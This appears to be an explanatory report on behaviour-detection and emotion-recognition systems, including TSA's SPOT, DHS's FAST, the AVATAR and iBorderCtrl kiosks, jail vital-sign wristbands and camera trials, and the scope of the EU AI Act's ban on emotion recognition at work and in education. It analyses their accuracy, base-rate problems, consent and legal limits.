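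The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, tried to test SPOT. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT and 71,589 who were supposed to be chosen at random. DHS reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on how "high-risk" was defined. GAO reran the analysis and generally got the same numbers, but found that the comparison was unfair in several ways.

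- **Expectations:** officers knew which passengers SPOT had chosen, and may have searched the others less carefully.
- **Starting points:** SPOT passengers began the interview with the points that had got them pulled aside, while the others began at or near zero. Suppose an officer calls the police at six points and SPOT passengers start with four. Two points' worth of fidgeting would then bring the police to a SPOT passenger but not to a random one, and nobody gets arrested without meeting the police.
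- **Selection:** some officers made up their own method of choosing at random, such as calling out a number and stopping that passenger. Some airports left out types of passenger whom managers thought it unreasonable to search.
- **Season:** 61% of the random group, but only 33% of the SPOT group, passed through between July and September, when the mix of travellers may differ.

Arrests were also a poor proxy for terrorism. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for reasons such as outstanding warrants and public drunkenness, while every arrest in the random group involved a forged document or a serious prohibited or illegal item.

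GAO also cited a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Officers referred passengers chosen for their behaviour for further questioning more often than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when researchers compared the first group with people who had similar physical attributes, and they attributed the original result mainly to profiling. Profiling was also a concern in the United States. In 2009 officers at Philadelphia airport picked out Nicholas George, a student who was carrying Arabic flash cards. Police handcuffed and detained him for four hours before releasing him without charge.

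In 2011 and 2012, TSA officers at 49 airports pulled aside about 61,000 people. They referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those pulled aside. At 13 minutes each, the checks took about 13,000 hours. Officers varied widely in how often they found travellers suspicious. They pulled aside between 0 and 26 people per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers pulled aside no one in two years. Most of this variation was associated with the airport where an officer worked, so differences in passengers may explain some of it, as TSA suggested.

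By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the screening worked. DHS disagreed and said GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors. TSA nevertheless cut the funding and shortened its list of signs to 36, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are.

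TSA then offered 178 sources in support of the new list. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of them were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three provided valid evidence, which supported eight of the signs. The other 28 may still be useful, but TSA had offered no valid evidence for them after more than a decade of using behaviour detection. BuzzFeed put the programme's size at about 2,400 officers and its cost at $186 million in 2017. In a separate review that year, GAO found that TSA still had no data on whether the programme was effective.

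DHS also studied whether SPOT officers could see the same signs on live video as in person, according to i360Gov.

### FAST: heart and breathing sensors

At the same time, DHS pursued a more ambitious project, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which would scan travellers from a distance for signs of "malintent", the department's word for an intention to cause harm. Its sensors included thermal cameras, equipment for measuring pupils and body movement, and a laser radar that detected heartbeat and breathing. An algorithm would combine the signals and recommend some people for a closer check. The designers began with questions, as in a polygraph test, but planned to replace them with sounds or pictures, possibly of a known terrorist. Such a picture might well raise the heart rate of anyone who recognised the person, including travellers who intended no harm.

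In 2010, FAST was receiving about $10 million a year. Much of the sensor work went to the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts, including a one-year, $2.6 million contract described in Defense Daily's *DHS Awards $2.6M to Draper Labs for Physiological Sensing*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained many of the planning papers through freedom of information requests. A fact sheet among them reports four studies and two demonstrations with more than 800 participants, and an accuracy of up to 81% in the laboratory.

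The 81% came from contact sensors, which touch the skin, although FAST was meant to work without them. The fact sheet lists improving the remote sensors' signals among the remaining tasks. Robert Burns, who managed the programme, gave a laboratory figure of about 75% without saying which sensors it came from. The published evidence was even more limited. Daniel Martin, FAST's director of research, and two colleagues studied 40 Arabic-speaking men and found a link between intent to deceive and a breathing-related change in heart rhythm.

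Even 81% accuracy would be far too low for airport screening. Schneier (2012), in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes an essay that assumes one traveller in a million is about to commit an attack. If FAST correctly classified 81% of attackers and 81% of other travellers, it would flag about 190,000 innocent people per million screened. Giving each of them a 13-minute check like SPOT's would take about 41,000 hours, and FAST would still have a 19% chance of missing the attacker.

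The department held its first field test of FAST in early 2011, at a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. It planned to recruit 100 to 200 people with food-service experience, who would believe they had been hired for a day's work at a VIP event. The researchers would give some a harmful task and others a harmless one. Under the plan, participants would sign consent forms beforehand and receive a full explanation afterwards, although EPIC calls FAST covert surveillance.

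The papers also show that the sensors needed a lot of preparation. Technicians put extra lights and white equipment in a concrete-block passageway, then adjusted and calibrated the apparatus for each of six people and recorded them for at least 30 seconds. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* that an iris scan or fingerprint check is enough to raise most honest travellers' heart rates.

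DHS declined to release the FAST results. EPIC noticed new contracts in 2014 and sued for more documents the next year, but no public record shows that FAST ever screened ordinary travellers.

### AVATAR: an interview with a kiosk

Researchers at the University of Arizona built the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessment in Real Time (AVATAR), a kiosk where an animated face interviews people. Cameras, a microphone and an eye tracker can record their reactions. DHS funded the work through a research centre at the university. The kiosk compares each answer with the same person's other answers, so that it doesn't flag people simply for being nervous throughout.

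This personal baseline doesn't help someone who becomes nervous at one question because it is embarrassing or confusing. Each question also adds another chance for error. If an honest person's voice has a 1% chance of seeming abnormal on any one answer, an interview of 20 questions will produce at least one false flag for about 18% of honest people.

The kiosk was first tested in real use at Nogales, on Arizona's border with Mexico, with people applying for a pass that speeds up crossings. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues report 258 completed interviews, mostly with yes-or-no questions, in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*. There was little time to prepare, so the kiosk analysed only voices. It showed officers which answers seemed unusual, and every applicant saw an officer afterwards.

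The team tested whether the kiosk could run in a working office and left the accuracy of its flags for later studies. Nobody checked which applicants had lied, and probably few had, because they had already passed background checks. The practical problems were background noise, people who answered too early, and applicants too tall or too short for the equipment. Applicants generally accepted the kiosk, and 47% chose Spanish when the team added it.

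Tests elsewhere provide little more evidence about accuracy. In autumn 2011 border guards in Poland built fake bombs, packed them in suitcases and tried to get past a prototype. Route Fifty's *Avatar screens border-crossers in Arizona* (2012) reports that it flagged every "bomber" and some innocent people. That result is impossible to interpret without knowing how many innocent people it flagged, since a machine that flagged everybody would also catch every bomber. In December 2013 Frontex, the EU's border agency, sponsored a trial on arriving passengers at Bucharest airport, where the kiosk measured "behavior, physiology, and verbal responses", according to the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). Canada's border agency tested the system in 2016.

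The developers have claimed a success rate of 60% to 75%. Suppose the kiosk reaches 75% for both liars and honest people, and 100 of 10,000 applicants lie. It would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest applicants. If officers interviewed only those people, they would skip about three quarters of their interviews, but 25 liars would get a pass without meeting an officer. Whether the time saved justifies missing those liars depends on how many liars the officers would have caught, which the trials did not measure.

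The case for an automated interviewer rests on questioning as well as sensors. GAO noted in 2013 that some newer studies had found more promising results from interviewing techniques, such as asking questions a liar doesn't expect, and from automated analysis. A kiosk could at least ask everyone the same questions in the same way. But DHS found AVATAR too slow for operational use, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*. GlobalSpec reported that Aaron Elkins, one of AVATAR's developers, took the project to San Diego State University, where he was still looking for a government agency to adopt it.

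### iBorderCtrl and the fight over its documents

The EU paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. Travellers would register at home before their trip, upload their documents and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed them. Software from Manchester Metropolitan University scored small movements of the face and head for signs of deceit. At the border, guards would see the resulting risk score alongside the results of fingerprint, face and document checks.

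The developers' published accuracy test involved about 30 volunteers in a role-play about packing a suitcase, in which some told the truth about its contents and the rest lied. The software was right about three quarters of the time. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The volunteers also had nothing to lose if the software caught them lying.

The project planned pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered all 16 questions truthfully. The software classified four answers as lies. One test can't establish an error rate, but this result is about what one would expect from software that is wrong a quarter of the time. No member state adopted the system.

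Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the agency that managed the grant for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency refused most of the request, citing the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court partly agreed with him, ruling that the agency had failed to decide on some of the documents and should have considered releasing parts of others. But it let the agency withhold commercially sensitive material, reasoning that the public could debate the technology using the results the project had to publish.

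Breyer appealed, arguing that citizens should be able to examine surveillance technology while it is still in development. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Both rulings were about access to the documents, and neither court had to decide whether the lie detector worked or whether border guards could lawfully use it.

### What border cameras do in 2026

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is now testing cameras that verify travellers' identities as they walk. The software compares each traveller's face with a stored photograph and does not estimate pulse, stress or honesty. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026) covers a trial at Progreso, Texas. CBP also wants walk-through matching at 38 airport terminals, according to *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery,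 2026). Members of its Global Entry programme would no longer have to stop and align with a camera.

Pulse measurement would be hard to add because travellers would have to pause for it, and CBP is trying to remove that pause. Software can match a face from one clear frame, but it needs several seconds of video to find a heartbeat. Someone walking at a typical 1.4 metres a second crosses a five-metre filming area in about 3.6 seconds, enough time for about four heartbeats at 72 beats a minute. A clip that short can't separate frequencies less than about 17 beats a minute apart, and the rhythm of the person's steps falls within the same range as the pulse.

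To get a usable pulse reading from video, CBP would have to make travellers stand still or film them along a much longer corridor, in steady light, and keep lightly compressed video instead of a single picture. Radar would also require travellers to stand still. Researchers would then have to test the readings against an ECG on moving travellers of every skin tone, and show separately that a raised pulse predicts something an officer needs to know. Research on stress and emotion gives little reason to expect that it does.

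If the cameras already recorded suitable video, much of the change could be made in software, and travellers might not notice it. Identity matching would give the agency a baseline pulse for each regular traveller, though carrying a heavy suitcase could raise their pulse above it.

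## How have police and prisons used emotion and vital-sign monitoring?

People in police custody or jail can't leave, unlike the travellers in the border trials. Some police forces have shown interest in software marketed as able to read a suspect's feelings, while jails have mainly bought devices to monitor people for medical emergencies. The evidence about jails is much better, because American counties announce their contracts and let reporters in. Most public evidence about emotion recognition in policing comes from sellers, a few outside researchers and one anonymous engineer. It therefore matters whether an agency has used a system in daily work, tested it, bought it or only seen it advertised.

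### Emotion recognition in Chinese policing

Exhibitors at China's 2019 Public Security Expo advertised emotion recognition for crime prevention, according to Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech* (2019). *Emotional Entanglement*, a study of the Chinese market published by the human rights group ARTICLE 19 in January 2021, identified dozens of companies selling such tools for schools, transport and public security, including cameras for watching a suspect's face during an interrogation, according to The Star's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021). Advertising these tools doesn't establish that police have bought them. Shazeda Ahmed, who co-wrote the study, goes a little further, listing lie detection during police interrogations among the applications she found, according to the AI Now Institute.

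The Chinese company Taigusys claimed to have installed its systems in prisons, at police checkpoints, and in schools and care homes, Taipei Times (2021) reported. Chen, a company representative, argued that such technology could have prevented a June 2020 attack in Guangxi in which a security guard stabbed 41 people. This assumes that the guard's face would have revealed the danger beforehand, and that staff could have distinguished him from everyone else the software rated as angry.

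According to RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), a software engineer told the BBC in May 2021 that he had installed emotion recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He said police locked people into restraint chairs, and the software displayed each person's expression as a pie chart, with red for a negative or anxious state. The Daily Beast's *China Subjected Uighurs to Cruel Tests of Facial Recognition Systems* quotes him as saying that the aim was "pre-judgement" without credible evidence. Anyone in a restraint chair is likely to be anxious, so a large red slice is not evidence of guilt.

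The engineer spoke anonymously because he feared for his safety, and the BBC did not name his employer. HSToday reports that he showed reporters five photographs of detainees on whom he said police had tested the system. Photographs can't confirm that, but Axios reported that China said in 2019 it was rolling out the technology in Xinjiang, which fits his account. The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to the claims, but said that China guarantees the rights of all ethnic groups. The testing is plausible, but the details depend on one witness. All these accounts are at least five years old, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese police use in 2026.

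### The camera trials at British railway stations

Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's tracks and largest stations, tested AI cameras at eight stations over about two years. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the planning papers through a freedom of information request and publicised them in June 2024 in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*. As of April 2023, each station had between five and seven AI cameras or sensors, according to TechSpot. Most of the intended uses were about safety, such as spotting trespassers, overcrowding and slippery floors.

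In one use, headed "Demographics", a camera photographed passengers as they crossed a virtual tripwire near the ticket barriers. The pictures were sent to Amazon's Rekognition software, which can estimate age, sex and emotion. The papers suggested that "potentially the customer emotion metric could be used to measure satisfaction", Security Today reports. They also mentioned advertising and retail revenue, according to The Press and Journal. The cameras did not identify anybody by name.

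Network Rail confirmed that it had used Rekognition to record passengers' sex and age range, and said that this part of the programme had ended. It denied that any emotions had been analysed, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*. The denial is compatible with the papers, since Network Rail may have had access to emotion data, or even received it, without using it. On this evidence, Network Rail tested the estimates of age and sex and at least considered using emotion data. The papers don't support headlines that said it had tested emotion detection on commuters. Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator.

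In a separate trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, software alerted staff to aggressive behaviour, one of up to 77 things it could spot, according to The Week's *How AI is used in UK train stations*. Staff could check on screen whether two people were fighting, but not whether a commuter was dissatisfied.

At least one British police force has sought technology closer to mood detection. In 2020, newspapers reported that Lincolnshire Police had won Home Office money to try out cameras in Gainsborough that could search footage for people by mood, as well as by items such as hats and glasses. This was a planned trial, which is weaker evidence of police use than a purchase.

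### Why jails monitor vital signs

Nearly 4,000 people died in American jails between 2019 and 2023, according to an incomplete federal database cited in Boise State Public Radio's *Can a biometric bracelet keep people from dying in jail?* (2025). Many people arrive at jail drunk, in withdrawal or with an untreated illness, and some hide what they have taken. In Ashland County, Ohio, staff typically check on prisoners once an hour, so someone whose breathing fails just after a check could die before the next one.

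The most widely reported device is OverWatch, a wristband from 4Sight Labs. It measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, which is the same principle as a camera reading but with a controlled light and direct contact. It also tracks blood oxygen, skin temperature and movement, and alerts staff when a reading crosses a threshold. Its maker counted 61 local jurisdictions using it or training to use it in September 2025, and about 75 institutions by June 2026, according to WYSU's *Why jail officials believe a biometric bracelet could save lives* (2026).

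Jails also have a financial motive. Anderson, in *World of Wearables*, cites research that found awards of more than $292 million in lawsuits over jail deaths between 2015 and 2020. Anderson works for a company that sells tracking systems to jails, but Ashland's sheriff also says that one such case "could break the county". Ashland paid about $40,000 for three years, using opioid settlement money. Flagler County, Florida, used its inmate welfare fund, 99.5 WLOV reports.

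Suicide was the most common allegation in the lawsuits that Anderson cites, at 35%, compared with 19% for drug deaths. At best, a wristband detects the fall in oxygen or change in movement once an attempt has begun, which leaves staff a few minutes to reach the cell. The rescues that officials have described in detail involved drugs, alcohol withdrawal and infection, so the evidence that wristbands save lives is weakest for suicide.

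### Lives saved and alarms missed

Officials in Broomfield County, Colorado, say vital-sign monitoring saved three lives in its first year. Two of those people had taken drugs without telling staff, and the alerts came about 14 hours after they arrived, according to the American Jail Association. These cases are persuasive because staff didn't know to look for an overdose. In Ashland, an alert led staff to a man whose heart had slowed during alcohol withdrawal, and he went to intensive care. The nurse there thought her team would have caught it anyway, but a little later.

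*ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology* (2026), Allegheny County's announcement of a rollout at the Pittsburgh jail, credits the system with more than 174 life-saving interventions among more than 50,000 people over 4 million hours of monitoring. The jails that bought the system reported and verified those interventions, and a count like this would include a case such as Ashland's even if the man would have survived without the alert.

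The number of alarms per rescue is also high. Blue Ribbon News' *AI-Powered Tools Protecting Detainees in Rockwall County Detention Center* (2026) reports that 192 people in a Texas jail wore the bands for 48,926 hours and set off 705 critical alerts, one for every 69 hours of wear. The county describes the alerts as selective enough to limit alarm fatigue. But if the rate were the same everywhere, 4 million hours would have produced about 58,000 critical alerts, around 330 for each life-saving intervention. At that rate, a jail with 137 people wearing the bands, as Philadelphia had when reporters visited in 2025, would get a critical alert about every half hour.

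Philadelphia's staff say false alarms are common, but they don't mind them because the wristbands also caught two life-threatening emergencies, one of them a woman's serious neck infection. While a nurse was demonstrating the system to the reporters, a false alarm went off elsewhere in the building because someone had rolled over on the device. The nurse tried to trigger an alarm herself by banging a wristband against her hand and then a wall, but it didn't go off. The company's chief executive explained that staff had tested that band the same way earlier in the day, and that it stopped responding to that kind of movement once they cleared the alert. If the software treats a prisoner's movements the same way, clearing the alert for one seizure could suppress the alert for the next.

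Only two people had died in Philadelphia's jails by that point in 2025, compared with a recent average of 11 a year. The drop can't be credited to the bands, because they arrived in April, when the city was also hiring guards and improving the jails after losing a lawsuit, and the jail population had fallen to a 33-year low. People also wear the bands only for their first five days in jail, and some deaths happen later.

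Other jails have had trouble running the equipment. Albuquerque's jail cancelled its contract in 2024 because the battery lasted two hours, which the company blamed on an older version. In Georgia, Fulton County's commissioners withdrew $2.1 million in October 2023 from a rival firm, Talitrix. The firm was supposed to supply 1,000 wristbands, but only 15 were in use, according to ABC News' *Sheriff in Georgia promises to pay security company $1.4 million*.

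Alerts save lives only if someone responds, as English psychiatric wards found when staff muted theirs. David Fathi, director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) National Prison Project, says many prisoners already have alarm buttons, but nobody comes when they press them. He expects jails to buy wristbands instead of hiring doctors.

### Cameras that look for breathing

4Sight Labs now also sells software that uses a jail's existing cameras. The company's *OptiGuard* describes how the software outlines each person in a cell, looks for movement and, if it finds none, searches for the slight motion of breathing. It can cover four people per cell. The company says the system has been in use in detention sites since early 2026, but does not name the sites. Rockwall County's commissioners have approved a trial.

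Breathing is a sensible choice because it is easier than a pulse to detect from a ceiling. Contact-free monitoring is also harder to sabotage, which is why the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, saw promise in a wall-mounted radar for suicide watch. But the company's software also logs meals, medical visits and welfare checks, and produces reports that a jail can use when someone questions its conduct. These logs could expose officers who skip their rounds, a real problem according to Fathi, but they also turn a system for detecting deaths into a general record of what happens in the cell.

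Harris County, Texas, has so far only asked companies for information about AI cameras for its jail, according to ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026). One vendor's chief executive said his cameras could also retrace a prisoner's movements over a day. Tracy Woodson-Smith, whose son died after a medical emergency in the jail in 2023, supports using the cameras and thinks one might have alerted the guards.

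### Consent and the use of the data

Each jail sets its own rules on refusal.

| Place | Who wears a device | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwall County, Texas | Volunteers | Nothing, since wearing it is voluntary |
| Philadelphia | People in their first five days | They may opt out, though one wearer said "You got to" |
| Ashland County, Ohio | People whom a nurse judges to be at risk | Staff confine them to certain parts of the jail |
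| Florida, according to Dorchester (2024), in *Wristwatched* | Prisoners told to wear a health monitor | They lose privileges and time off for good behaviour |

There is a reasonable case for compulsory monitoring. A prisoner can't call an ambulance, so the jail has a duty to notice when one is needed, and a person who is overdosing may be unable to consent to anything. George Beckett, a Philadelphia prisoner with a seizure disorder, found the band uncomfortable but reassuring. The argument is strongest for a few days of acute risk and weaker for a plan like the one in Arlington County, Virginia, where everybody booked into the jail could eventually get a monitor (WTOP, 2023).

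Detained psychiatric patients can't leave either, but the staff who monitor their pulse are there to treat them. A jail that collects these readings also punishes drug use, and many of the people it holds are awaiting trial. A racing heart may prompt a nurse to treat withdrawal and an officer to search the cell. Dorchester, a law clerk at the privacy group EPIC, warns that officers could mistake a medical crisis for drug use, and that prosecutors could use health or location data against the wearer. Wearers can't see their own readings.

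The maker, 4Sight Labs, overstates the law when it claims in *Data Privacy* that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, makes it illegal to use the data in court against a prisoner. HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, not everybody who holds health data. It also lets a provider disclose records under a court order, or to a jail for law enforcement on its premises. The company lets each jail decide how long to keep the data, but recommends keeping it for a while because it "has helped agencies defend against lawsuits", so a prisoner's readings can help a jail defend itself against a suit by the prisoner's family.

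Some of the data goes beyond health. Allegheny County lists "stress levels" among the measurements, but its jail uses the bands on people in withdrawal, which can itself raise the heart rate. According to Dorchester, Talitrix designed its Fulton County wristbands to track prisoners' heartbeats and locations and to map their interactions. *This Surveillance System Tracks Inmates Down to Their Heart Rate* (*WIRED*) reports a plan for about 450 prisoners there to wear them, including people in the psychiatric and acute medical wards. *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (Kimery, 2026) describes the rules on consent, retention and secondary use as inconsistent.

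### How common are these uses?

If all of the roughly 75 institutions the maker counts were local jails, they would make up about one in 40 of the 3,000 or so in America. The count leaves out rival suppliers' customers, but it may overstate daily use. Allegheny County bought 100 devices, and days after the launch 13 of the 1,688 people in its jail were wearing one, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Lockup lookout* (2026).

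Purchasing records can overstate or understate how much monitoring takes place, as in Fulton County. The county contracted for 1,000 wristbands, but only 15 were in use. Yet under an earlier agreement that the sheriff's office made with Talitrix in September 2021, every prisoner in one annex wore a monitoring armband for several months. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that when commissioners asked why nobody had told them about it, an official replied that they hadn't asked.

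If an elected body that controls the budget can miss a programme of that size, outsiders are likely to miss others, especially in countries without freedom of information requests or a free press. Dozens of American jails monitor vital signs, and Chinese companies have sold emotion recognition for use in policing. But nobody outside the police can say how often they rely on an emotion score, or whether one has ever changed the outcome of a case.

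## What does the EU's ban on emotion recognition cover?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has banned software that infers people's emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025, apart from medical and safety uses. Police forces, border agencies and shops may still use such software on the public, subject to duties under the Act. Most of those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them to December 2027.

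### The wording of the Act

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as facial images, is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics".

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" only in workplaces and education institutions, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to vendors as well as employers and schools.

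The Act classes all other emotion recognition as high-risk, including workplace uses that qualify for the exception. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and let people oversee the results. Separately, an organisation that runs an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, so one with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Small and medium-sized companies, which include many emotion recognition vendors, face the lower amount, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000.

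### Weak science and unequal power

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and generalises poorly. Barrett and colleagues judged facial expressions by similar criteria. The second is that workers and students depend on the people monitoring them, so they are badly placed to refuse or to contest a wrong result.

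How long the ban can last depends partly on the main reason for it. Some commentators complain that lawmakers relied too heavily on the science being weak, because the case for the ban could disappear if the software improved. *Teaching without emotions*, an article about the ban in education, rejects that reading and argues that inferring people's inner states is inherently intrusive where power is unequal. On that view, better software would strengthen the case for a ban, since an employer who could accurately tell which staff were unhappy would have more power over them.

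Neither reason fully explains why the ban doesn't go further. Software that misreads a worker's face will misread a traveller's too, and a person in police custody has less power than most employees. Negotiation had a lot to do with the ban's limits. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the workplace ban, according to Wolters Kluwer. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that also covered police and border agencies, but the final text, which it negotiated with the member states, kept only work and education.

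### Smiles, fatigue and feelings

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission explained how it interprets the law in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed account of how regulators are likely to apply it.

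According to the Commission, the ban applies only if someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens in the area of work or education, and the purpose is not medical or safety-related. The main difficulty is deciding when software infers an emotion.

Software infers an emotion when it concludes from a smile that a person is happy, but not when it only records the smile. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. A shop could presumably count its cashiers' smiles too, as long as nobody used the count to judge how they felt. The cashiers would still be under much the same pressure to look cheerful, so the ban doesn't fully protect workers from having to control their expressions.

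Under the Act, physical states such as pain, fatigue and illness are not emotions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that pain and fatigue also change the face, so software can mistake them for emotions. It adds that the Act doesn't distinguish emotion from mood, which leaves the status of mood detection unclear.

The Commission otherwise reads "emotion" broadly. A vendor can't avoid the ban by claiming to detect an angry attitude instead of anger. A school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but may not use software to infer their interest and attention. Attention is not obviously an emotion, so this reading goes further than the wording of the Act requires. It would rule out classroom cameras like those Chinese media described in Hangzhou.

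The ban is also limited to inferences drawn from biometric data. It covers software that judges someone's feelings from the rhythm of their typing, but not software that judges them from the words of an email, because text is not biometric data.

The Commission lists heartbeats and ECGs among biometric signals, so a pulse measured from video should count as biometric data. But EU data-protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that allows someone to identify the person. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, according to the AI Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of that law. If a court adopted the narrower definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban, since a program can classify a face as angry without identifying the person.

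By contrast, there is little doubt that "workplace" has a broad meaning. The Commission counts shops, vehicles, building sites and video calls as workplaces, and says the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It is therefore illegal to use software that scores a candidate's expressions in a video interview, or that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video meetings, even if the aim of the tracking is to prevent conflict.

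### How the Commission reads the exception

The Commission reads the health exception narrowly, because employers could otherwise avoid the ban by presenting almost any monitoring of feelings as concern for staff. To count as therapeutic use, a system must be a medical device with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify, nor does software that looks for burnout or depression.

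Safety means protecting life and health. A company can't use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Even a real safety purpose has to pass further tests:

- The need must be explicit, and an employer's own convenience doesn't count.
- Any use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its length and on the number of people it covers.
- The employer must ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing.
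- The data may serve no other purpose.

The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand as a possible safeguard. In its clearest example of a lawful use, an employer may measure employees' anxiety or boredom only if high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone is operating dangerous machinery or handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer can't use the readings to assess the person's work.

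The exception also covers tools that help workers or students, such as those who are autistic or blind, understand other people's emotions. The person using the software is also the one who benefits, which greatly reduces the problem of unequal power.

Under this narrow reading, an employer in the EU could not offer general monitoring for burnout, even with a reliable tool that might help some workers. That loss is small for now, because heart signals are poor at distinguishing distress from effort. Member states may also pass stricter laws that benefit workers, and the Commission suggests that they could remove the medical exception at work altogether.

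### Five cases

| System | Does the ban apply? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry camera detects drowsiness | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| The same camera scores irritation | Yes, unless the use meets the safety tests | Irritation is an emotion, and the cab is a workplace |
| A voluntary wellness scan at work reports stress | Probably | Consent is not an exception |
| A call centre analyses its customers' voices | No, but the system is high-risk | The customers are not at work |
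| A border system infers travellers' intent | No, but the system is high-risk | The travellers are not at work or in education |

The drowsiness camera is the simplest case. The Act's preamble excludes systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents from its definition of emotion recognition, so neither the ban nor the duties for emotion recognition systems apply. If the fleet also used the camera's reports to evaluate drivers, the system could still be classed as high-risk, because the Act separately lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers.

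The same camera might need only a software update to score irritation. The fleet could reasonably argue that an irritated driver is dangerous and that a lorry is as hazardous as any factory machine, but it would still have to consider less intrusive methods. Sensors can already record harsh braking and cornering, which are more direct signs of danger than a driver's mood. The software would also have to detect irritation reliably. If drivers show the textbook angry face in only a minority of angry moments, as laboratory studies suggest, it is hard to call the score necessary for safety.

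The wellness scan is the least certain of the five cases. It doesn't matter that employees volunteer, because the Act makes no exception for consent. The Commission's refusal to allow general stress monitoring under the medical and safety exception makes sense only if it regards inferring stress as inferring an emotion. A vendor could reply that stress is a physical state like fatigue. It could also report only heart-rate variability, a measurement of the body, instead of stress. That change of label might change the legal position, even though the camera and the calculation would be the same.

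Whether the ban applies also depends on who sees the results. The Commission accepts that a call centre may use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the personnel department never sees the results and they can't affect promotion or anything else in the working relationship. An employer might offer a private stress score on similar terms, but this would be risky because the Commission lists assessing employees' well-being among prohibited uses. The ban doesn't cover an app that someone buys and uses at home. Similarly, the Commission allows students to choose language-learning apps that use emotion recognition but doesn't allow schools to require them.

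A call centre may analyse customers' voices to help agents deal with angry callers. It must tell callers that it does this, and the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027. Each call also contains the agent's voice, so the centre has to make sure the software isn't tracking staff. Cogito's system, which American insurers used on their agents, would break the ban in the EU, and the training allowance would not exempt it because supervisors saw the results. A centre could still transcribe its calls and have software score the agents' words, since text is not biometric data.

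The ban doesn't apply to travellers at a border, so a revived iBorderCtrl would be legal under Article 5(1)(f). It would be high-risk both as an emotion recognition system and as a "polygraph or similar tool", which the Act lists separately for police and migration authorities. Travellers might not learn that it was running, because the duty to inform people doesn't cover systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

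Article 5 also prohibits software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. This might apply to some border systems. The American project FAST, which tried to detect an intention to cause harm from travellers' pulse and breathing, comes close to that description. Software that only judges whether an answer is truthful is further from it, because it doesn't predict a crime.

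### Emotions but not intentions

The definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. Read literally, the ban might not apply to an employer who uses software to predict from faces on video calls which employees intend to resign, because an intention to resign is not an emotion.

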